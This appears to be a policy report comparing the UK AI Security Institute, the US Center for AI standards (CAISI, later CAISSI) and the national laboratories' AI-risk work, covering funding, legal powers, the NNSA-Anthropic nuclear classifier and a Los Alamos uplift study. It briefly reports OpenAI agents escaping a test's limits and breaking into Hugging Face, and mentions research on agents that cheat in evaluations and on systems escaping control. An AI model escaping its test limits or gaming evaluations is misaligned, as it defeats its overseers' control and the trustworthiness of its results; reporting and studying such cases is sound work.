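Only the first two deal mainly with people misusing AI. Alignment, control and autonomy concern what the system itself might do, and they are long-term scientific problems of the kind national laboratories exist to study.

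The institute also funds research elsewhere. In June 2026, it reported more than £15 million in grant funding. An earlier scheme, which opened in October 2024, offered grants of up to £200,000 for projects on AI safety in society at large. The institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

The AI Security Institute's own funding in June 2026 was £66 million per financial year, with what it called "long-term resourcing commitments". This is far less than Los Alamos's budget, but more than the budgets of some American centres with the same legal status as Los Alamos.

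The institute's computing comes partly from outside this budget. It has priority access to a public programme worth more than £1.5 billion, made up of the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for AI research, and a planned exascale machine, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, mentions Isambard-AI, a machine the government had announced for the Research Resource two months earlier. Other researchers also use the programme, so its total value doesn't show how many hours of computing the institute receives.

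On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, as part of a package ahead of the Budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is meant to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI through testing and research, and to develop technical standards. The Treasury called the funding "additional" but did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over two years, it would nearly double the June budget, but over four it would add £30 million a year, or 45%. Until the government specifies the period, nobody can properly compare the increase with the budgets of other institutes or of the companies.

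### What the institute cannot do

No Act of Parliament created the institute or gives it any powers. It cannot make a company hand over a model, answer questions or report an accident, and it cannot delay a release or force a product off the market. When its testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, and publish the finding if it is safe to do so.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Such disagreements are the most serious case. If the institute concluded that a model could help an amateur spread a disease, but the company believed its safeguards were good enough, the company would decide whether to deploy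 the model. Ministers could not easily overrule it. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British system.

Four other gaps arise before a release. Britain lacks legal rights of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, sufficient controls on what companies train and use internally, and any requirement to produce evidence of safety. After something goes wrong, companies have no general duty to report it and victims have inadequate means of redress. The remaining three gaps are a lack of agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

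The lack of a statute also makes it easier for the government to change or close the institute. Ministers renamed it in 2025 and merged its department in 2026 without passing a law about it, and they could cut or close it in the same way. No statute sets out the institute's duties to Parliament either. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the business committee was then called, complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and heard nothing definite for almost two months. It was then offered a date during a recess, when members were away.

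### Should it have legal powers?

Before 2026, when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that the government was drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. An arm's-length body is a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. By November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

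Pressure returned after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Early access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

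The government was reluctant to legislate but did not rule it out. In a letter to the business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan declined at Labour's conference to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

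This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, said that Narayan was overstating the position in English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but the training isn't banned. More importantly, the institute mostly tests models from American companies, and rules about training in Britain have little effect on models that are trained abroad and sold in Britain. When the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened there.

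Narayan had given a better reason in April, that AI is a general-purpose technology, so most of it should be regulated where people use it. A hospital regulator understands diagnostic software better than a general AI office would. But this reasoning fails for the systems Narayan was asked about, those with dangerous offensive capabilities, because a criminal gang or a terrorist will not submit to a regulator at the point of use. A law could reach only the developer in time.

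The committee concedes that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction make most of the most advanced models, so a British law might not reach them. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company that wanted British customers might comply, or it might launch in Britain later than elsewhere. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights for anybody to download would lose little by ignoring the law. A law alone would not have settled the September dispute, because a company would have faced a request from the White House and a legal order from London at the same time.

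Legally requiring companies to cooperate could also damage their relationship with the institute. They have so far given it help that would be difficult to define in a statute, such as their engineers' time and explanations of how they develop their models. Under a legal duty, their lawyers might advise them to provide only what the law required. But a company has the least reason to cooperate voluntarily when it expects a damaging result, which is when its cooperation matters most. A statute could require a minimum level of cooperation and leave companies free to offer more.

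Giving the government powers need not turn the institute into a regulator. The committee wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers. A separate regulator could demand access and order delays, while the institute supplied the technical judgement, much as a national laboratory does for its sponsor. The institute's scientists could then keep talking frankly to companies without being the people who punish them. The committee also thinks no single measure is enough, so alongside targeted legislation it suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

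Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead propose that the institute make itself useful in ways that depend less on privileged access, though they accept that only legislation could change its dependence on goodwill. It could help British firms that test AI systems become trusted suppliers, partly by turning Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. It could also lead research on how to verify what AI developers are doing and trace the actions of AI agents. This would make the institute more resilient if a foreign government or a company denied it access again. However, the proposal would not give Britain earlier warning of what an unreleased model can do, and ministers would have to widen the institute's remit for it to support an industry.

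The government's tone changed on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before MPs after the institute's directors warned in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. The verification would involve independent experts, who might work inside the AI companies. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", to continue during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. They closely match several of the gaps the committee identified. But experts can work inside a company only if it lets them in or a law requires it to, so the principles again raise the question of legal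 powers.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government announced a second institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab, on the same day as the £120 million. The lab will use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will work with public health, animal health and defence agencies. The lab accounts for £100 million of a £165 million biosecurity initiative. The rest will pay for better surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens.

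In form this is closer to an American national laboratory than the AI Security Institute is, because the government will pay for a public mission while an outside organisation employs the scientists. That might let the lab offer better salaries. But Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the announcement included no director, site or start date, and no period for the government's money. Much of the support will not be money at all:

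| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, with model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its Gemini and science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British firm | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

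The headline figure of "up to £300 million" combines government money with company credits. The lab can use the government's £100 million to pay a virologist or equip a laboratory, but it can spend Anthropic's credits only on Anthropic's models. The credits also cost a company less than their face value if it charges customers more than it spends on computing. Earlier in October, Nvidia had similarly pledged $250 million in computing power to British AI safety research.

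These gifts are useful to a lab that wants to design vaccines with the best available AI, since companies have good reasons to restrict their most advanced biological capabilities to people they trust. The conflict of interest is also milder than it would be at the AI Security Institute, because the lab's initial job is to use AI against disease, not to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's products are safe.

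It does not disappear, however. Scientists who use these models every day in work on dangerous pathogens may be among the first to notice that one of them gives too much help to a would-be attacker. They would have to report a problem with a product whose maker supplies much of their computing. Even without a threat from the company, a lab has a reason to be tactful if it expects to ask for more credits next year, and software and methods built around one firm's models are expensive to move. Under the American rules, the operator of a national laboratory must be free of organisational conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic will be suppliers and donors rather than operators, but donors can also influence an organisation.

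MPs were already wary because of a related dispute. In her September letter, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to remain chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him stand aside from particular decisions.

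The lab's independence will depend largely on terms that the government has yet to publish. If the companies commit their credits for several years and cannot withdraw them after an unwelcome finding, the lab will have much less reason to be cautious. It would also help to require the lab's scientists to report dangerous model behaviour directly to the AI Security Institute, and to have at least two suppliers for every important task, which is possible because several competing companies are involved. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which could reduce the lab's reliance on the companies if the donors are not heavily invested in them.

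## How was the US centre set up, and why has it been unstable?

The US centre is about as old as the British institute. The Biden administration announced it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 under the name US AI Safety Institute. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement methods and technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, the institute had an initial budget of $10 million in March, and its consortium had more than 280 members by December.

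NIST was an attractive home for the institute because it had worked with American industry on standards for over a century, and many organisations already used its guidance on managing AI risks. It also isn't a regulator, which presumably made companies more willing to show it unreleased models. But being part of NIST gave the institute no legal powers and very little protection from political change. The institute has had three names in three years, and in 2026 it lost two directors in four months.

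### From "safety" to "innovation"

The institute's original task, according to *Trump admin takes safety out of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025), was to assess the risks of AI systems, working with the companies that made them. In June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the work continued under the mandate in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines on security. But it also received several tasks that had more to do with international competition:

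- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow how widely people adopt foreign systems;
- look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- represent the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology by foreign governments;
- help to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

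The word "safety" does not appear in the list of tasks. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That limit is awkward for a body meant to anticipate threats. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but they can't easily demonstrate a danger that next year's models will pose. When the British institute began studying how systems might escape their developers' control, it had few real incidents to cite. The words "such as" leave some room for other risks, and the centre's research blog, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes an article about AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

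People disagreed about how much had changed. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that wants the centre to have more money.

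MacKenzie was right about the testing, which survived. But the duty to resist foreign regulation is a real change, and it conflicts with the rest of the centre's work. If the centre finds that an American model is dangerous, it gives foreign governments an argument for regulating that model, so it has a diplomatic reason to keep the finding quiet. Jade Leung's two jobs created a milder conflict in Britain, which ended when Leung left them, but the American conflict is part of the centre's mandate.

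### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second renaming followed from a change in federal terminology, not from the centre's work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the White House thought the new term better captured the technology's promise and growing capabilities. By 12 October the news agency Reuters was using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The "AI" in the abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

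In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order defines it much more broadly, using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. So the centre still has the same systems to test. Its mandate repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". One of the few other differences is that it refers to "NIST staff" in places where the 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

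The new name may not last either. According to Giella, the order applies only to documents that are not statutes, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to keep using "artificial intelligence". If Congress wrote the centre into law, the centre might well get a fourth name.

### The money

Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. This included $55 million for AI research and measurement, with $10 million of that for the centre, according to a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations to the House committee that controls spending (ARI, 2026). The centre's initial budget in 2024 was also $10 million, so its funding has not grown while the models it tests have improved greatly.

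*NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives a slightly higher figure of $11 million for the centre's funding and shows the administration asking Congress to raise it to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The $10 million and $11 million figures both seem to be for fiscal 2026, because the presentation's total for NIST that year, $1,847.1 million, matches the letter's $1.85 billion. Most likely, Congress set aside $10 million for the centre by name and NIST added about $1 million from its general laboratory funds, although neither source confirms this.

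The request would have multiplied the centre's budget by about two and a half, while the administration wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The White House evidently valued the centre more than most of the rest of NIST. It said the money would help American AI spread around the world and beat foreign competitors, and would also pay for research on cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of the leading Chinese models.

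By 16 June the two chambers of Congress had not agreed on NIST's funding. The House's draft gave NIST about $1.3 billion in total, compared with the $854 million the administration had requested, but slightly less than requested for the laboratory programmes. Gates and Szakal give no separate figure for the centre in that draft. The new fiscal year began on 1 October, but the increase had apparently not arrived by 8 November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

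Some people in Congress think even $28 million would be far too little. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Given this support, the slow budget process and competing demands probably explain the lack of a larger budget better than open opposition does.

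### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns as its director, but he was out within a week. ABC News says he was fired. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American press coverage, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. A director might reasonably stand aside from decisions about a former employer's models. But many of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. If a dispute between the government and one company can disqualify that company's former staff, the centre will have trouble finding good candidates.

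The next director, Chris Fall, had unusually relevant experience. Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees most of the department's national laboratories, and had been acting head of the department's agency for ambitious energy research. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall's reasons are not public. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both positions in November.

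Fall may never have had full control of the centre. Around the time of the April appointments, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site The Information. A director in that position answers to NIST, the Commerce Secretary and two White House officials, and their priorities may differ.

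### Executive Order 14409

While the centre was changing directors, the White House set up a new system for testing frontier models and put other agencies in charge of it. On 2 June, Trump signed the order that created the system, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a White House signing ceremony over concerns about an order on AI. The signed order asks companies for about a month of early access to their models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

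The system concerns only what the order calls "covered frontier models", those with especially advanced abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. It is meant to work as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests and a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA makes the decision.
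3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before it becomes widely available.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order prohibits using this part to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

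The order does not mention the centre. Its parent agency, NIST, must be consulted about the design of the tests and the framework, but the NSA's director need not consult it before deciding that a particular model is covered. The June 2025 mandate had already partly established this division by putting the centre in charge of "unclassified evaluations" only. However, Reuters reports that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

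It makes sense to give the NSA the main role in judging cyber capabilities because its staff know how skilled attackers work and which weaknesses matter, and much of this knowledge is secret. However, the order does not cover biological or chemical dangers, so a model that could help an amateur grow a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. For those dangers the government still depends on the centre, with its $10 million and its voluntary agreements.

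The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for giving the NSA's director authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, when nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. A second criticism is that there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be worth a great deal to a company. The first criticism is more serious, because an evaluator that checks its own work can be wrong for years without finding out.

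The framework was due within 60 days, by 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the administration had finished on time and was discussing the next steps. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the testing the centre does or what happens when a model does badly.

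Two other events that summer confirmed that the centre no longer had a main role in the government's work on AI risk. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restriction by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The department can therefore take a model off the market, but that power belongs to the officials who control exports, not to those who test AI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate efforts to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but the centre was not among the bodies the White House named, according to the same Ukrainian summary.

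### Did the centre stop publishing?

The centre reportedly stopped publishing its assessments in June. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and on 8 November ABC News still described publication as stopped. The administration has not publicly explained the decision.

The halt was not quite complete, or it began later in the month than the reports suggest. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre must have published the assessment after that date, and probably before the renaming, because the title still uses the name CAISI. This single assessment does not show that regular publication has resumed.

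It may matter that the exception concerned a Chinese model, since criticism of a foreign competitor suits the administration, while criticism of an American model would embarrass a company it wants to succeed. There are also innocent explanations. The centre can test a downloadable model without permission, but its agreements with American companies may restrict what it can reveal about their unreleased models. The order of 2 June also moved the most sensitive cyber tests into a classified process, so some results that the centre would once have published may now be secret. The vacancy at the top could also have contributed, because an acting head with a whole agency to run has little time to defend a controversial report.

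Whatever the cause, the halt leaves hospitals, banks and software companies unable to prepare for dangers they have not heard about. Outside scientists cannot correct the centre's methods, and Congress cannot judge whether its funding is well spent. Public reports would also help the administration persuade Congress that the centre deserves the $28 million requested for it.

### Answering to the White House

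In October the centre's ties to the White House became closer. Reuters, again relaying The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and a need for the centre's leaders to be closer to decisions on AI. ABC News gave a slightly different account in November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

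The centre formally remains in the Commerce Department, so by November responsibility for judging frontier models was spread across the government:

| Office | Role |
|---|---|
| NIST director, in the Commerce Department | Acting head of the centre |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are "covered" because of their cyber capabilities |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Designed the voluntary testing framework |
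| White House science office and National Cyber Director | Reportedly supervise the centre's senior officials |
| Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton | Coordinates AI policy and leads a "Super Intelligence" task force |

This arrangement makes it hard to know who is responsible for acting on a warning. Suppose the centre's testers found that a new model was dangerously good at designing toxins. They might tell Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton, and each could assume that another was dealing with it. Studies of emergency preparedness have identified this kind of confusion as one reason alarming information fails to reach the people who could act on it.

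Critics of the closer ties, by contrast, fear that officials will alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The administration has so far relied heavily on the industry's good behaviour. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public interest.

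Others think the centre could gain from being close to the president. A small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, as the events of June and July showed. If the centre's officials work directly with the people who decide AI policy, those people may see its findings sooner, and the centre may get funding more easily. Britain's experience offers some support for this view, since its institute had direct access to the Prime Minister and ministers quickly used its results to warn businesses about Mythos.

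The evidence so far favours the critics, though it does not prove them right. No official is publicly known to have changed any of the centre's findings. The halt to publication came before the October plan, so the plan cannot have caused it, although Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been helping to manage the centre since April. But the promised benefits have yet to appear. The administration requested $28 million months before the reporting line changed, and nothing shows that the change has brought in more money. Influence is harder to measure, because advice that works inside a government often leaves no public trace.

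The British comparison is also limited because Britain's institute combined access to the Prime Minister with regular publication, while the US centre now has only the access. Publication let outsiders compare the British institute's findings with what ministers said about them. They could see, for example, that the ministers' letter on Mythos left out the institute's reservations about its own trend. If the US centre published an unwelcome assessment of a leading American model, that would be good evidence that it had remained independent despite its closeness to the White House. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it has nothing alarming to report or has been told to keep quiet.

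### What a law would change

The centre has been unstable because its mandate comes from the executive branch, which can rewrite it. Lutnick changed the centre's purpose with an announcement, and an order about vocabulary changed its name. Congress has given the centre some protection by setting aside money for it in the annual spending law, but it has to do so again every year.

Obernolte is sponsoring a bill to put the centre into statute. A bipartisan group in the Senate has also revived a bill on AI standards, which FedScoop says would create a programme of test facilities and a prize competition. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

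A law that only established the centre would stop a future secretary from closing it or giving it a completely different purpose. It might also help with recruitment, as experienced scientists are more likely to leave well-paid jobs for an organisation that will still exist in five years. Congress could approve a larger budget in the same law, perhaps the $100 million Obernolte has in mind, but that would only set a target. The committees that control spending would still have to provide the money each year.

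Yet a law that only guaranteed the centre's existence would have prevented almost none of the trouble in 2026. The administration could still have removed Burns, Fall could still have resigned, and the centre could still have stopped publishing. A law would need more specific provisions to deal with those problems. It could give the director a fixed term and a deputy who takes over automatically. It could require the centre to publish its assessments within a set time, except for dangerous details, and to send Congress whatever it withholds. It could also specify which official receives urgent warnings. Each of these provisions would reduce the president's control, so a president might resist them even while supporting a larger budget.

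Writing the present mandate into law carries some risk. If Congress copied the existing list of tasks, it would make permanent both the duty to oppose foreign regulation and the emphasis on risks that can already be demonstrated. A very detailed list could also go out of date within a year or two. It would be safer to define the purpose broadly, as finding out what advanced AI can do and what harm it may cause, and to be strict about independence and publication. The rules for national laboratories similarly combine a long-term mission with strict conditions on independence.

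## What do the existing national laboratories do about AI threats?

The US centre's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, but some of the most dangerous information a model could reveal is classified. Many of the people who know this information work at the Energy Department's laboratories. Since 2024 several of these laboratories have studied the risks of AI models, often with the companies that make them. They have helped build a safeguard that one company now uses, and have run a small experiment in biology. But most of their work on AI is meant to speed up science and engineering. A laboratory that relies on a company's models for that work may find it awkward to report that those models are dangerous.

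### Knowledge, computers and people

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work on American nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Energy Department. Their scientists can compare an AI model's answers about these weapons with the real designs and see whether the answers include details that are not in the published literature.

Checking answers in this way requires computers approved for secret material. In June, NNSA (2026) launched a cloud system, developed with Amazon Web Services, for "Secret/Restricted Data", where Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. Livermore's El Capitan, which topped the ranking of the world's supercomputers in November 2024 and June 2025, had moved to the classified network by March 2025. According to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which grades the company that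 runs Livermore, the laboratory was also preparing a dedicated AI system that would eventually join that network. The government bought El Capitan mainly for weapons research, so its size does not show how much computing power AI evaluators receive.

NNSA also credited Livermore's experts with helping to shape a method that "has transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks", but gave no details. NNSA uses these grades to set the contractor's fee. In fiscal 2025, about $20.4 million of the fee depended on nuclear weapons work and $5.1 million on global nuclear security. AI risk took up one sentence in the security category, among many about inspections, exercises and training. The laboratory therefore has the expertise to work on AI threats, but little financial reason to prioritize them.

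### Why a nuclear test needs people with clearances

Suppose a tester asks a model how part of a weapon works and gets three different answers. A tester without a security clearance cannot tell which is right, and a cleared scientist who tells the company that the second is correct has disclosed a secret, even though the model wrote the answer. The list of questions can be sensitive too, because it shows which facts the testers think matter. Much of the test and most of its results therefore have to stay classified, so the company needs to fix a weakness that nobody is allowed to describe to it.

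Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the company's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to make them misbehave in order to find their weaknesses. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

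The agency then used what it had learned to list warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic without revealing the secrets behind the warning signs. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

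Testing the classifier also raised a privacy problem, because Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used examples from NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

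### How good is the nuclear classifier?

In the published test, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are good, but they come from an artificial mixture of prompts. Since every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, the share of harmful prompts in the test must satisfy:

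*5.2% × share of harmful prompts = 3.8%*

The share is therefore about 73%. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true error rate of 3 or 4%.

In real use, almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is a student, an engineer or someone following the news. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

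Anthropic saw a mild version of this problem when it began using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. These detections are better evidence than the artificial test because nobody wrote the prompts to suit the classifier, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts the team tried or how many got through.

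Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the company's promise security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The doubt is reasonable, but a model might combine scattered public facts into something the government would consider secret, and one reason to have cleared staff test it was to find out whether it can. A filter can also identify someone trying to build a weapon, even if the model doesn't know enough to help. The red-teaming findings remain undisclosed, so the public cannot judge how serious the original danger was.

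A company can also use the filter only on conversations that pass through its own service, not on those of someone who has downloaded a model and runs it privately. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which could extend the protection to other companies' services but not to models whose weights are public.

The partnership's current status is unclear because of a separate dispute. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts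 with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

Some testing with the government continued. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described recent cooperation between the company and US agencies in June on weaknesses in computer systems, not on nuclear knowledge. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published on 1 September with the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, list tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks but have no section on nuclear risks. Tests for nuclear risks may have continued in secret, but the document doesn't show whether they did.

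### Los Alamos and the ten volunteers

Biological threats are different because the necessary information is often public, and a lack of practical skill usually stops untrained people from using it. The most important question is therefore whether people who follow a model's advice can make an experiment work, which a written exam for the model doesn't measure.

In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would study how much AI helps people with biological work in a physical laboratory, under a new Los Alamos group for assessing AI risks. Los Alamos National Laboratory said the study would test how much a model that could see and hear would help experts, but the pilot study tested beginners. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked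 in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a safe and common task. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

| Result | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
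| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Chemical test confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The group with AI did better by every measure, but the difference could easily be luck. If four of the ten people were going to succeed at the first attempt with or without the model, at least three of them would have been in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Scientists also gave hints to volunteers who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with a benefit from AI but accept that the study was too small to establish one. Los Alamos National Laboratory is less careful in its own summary, where it says the findings show ways AI can improve beginners' skills.

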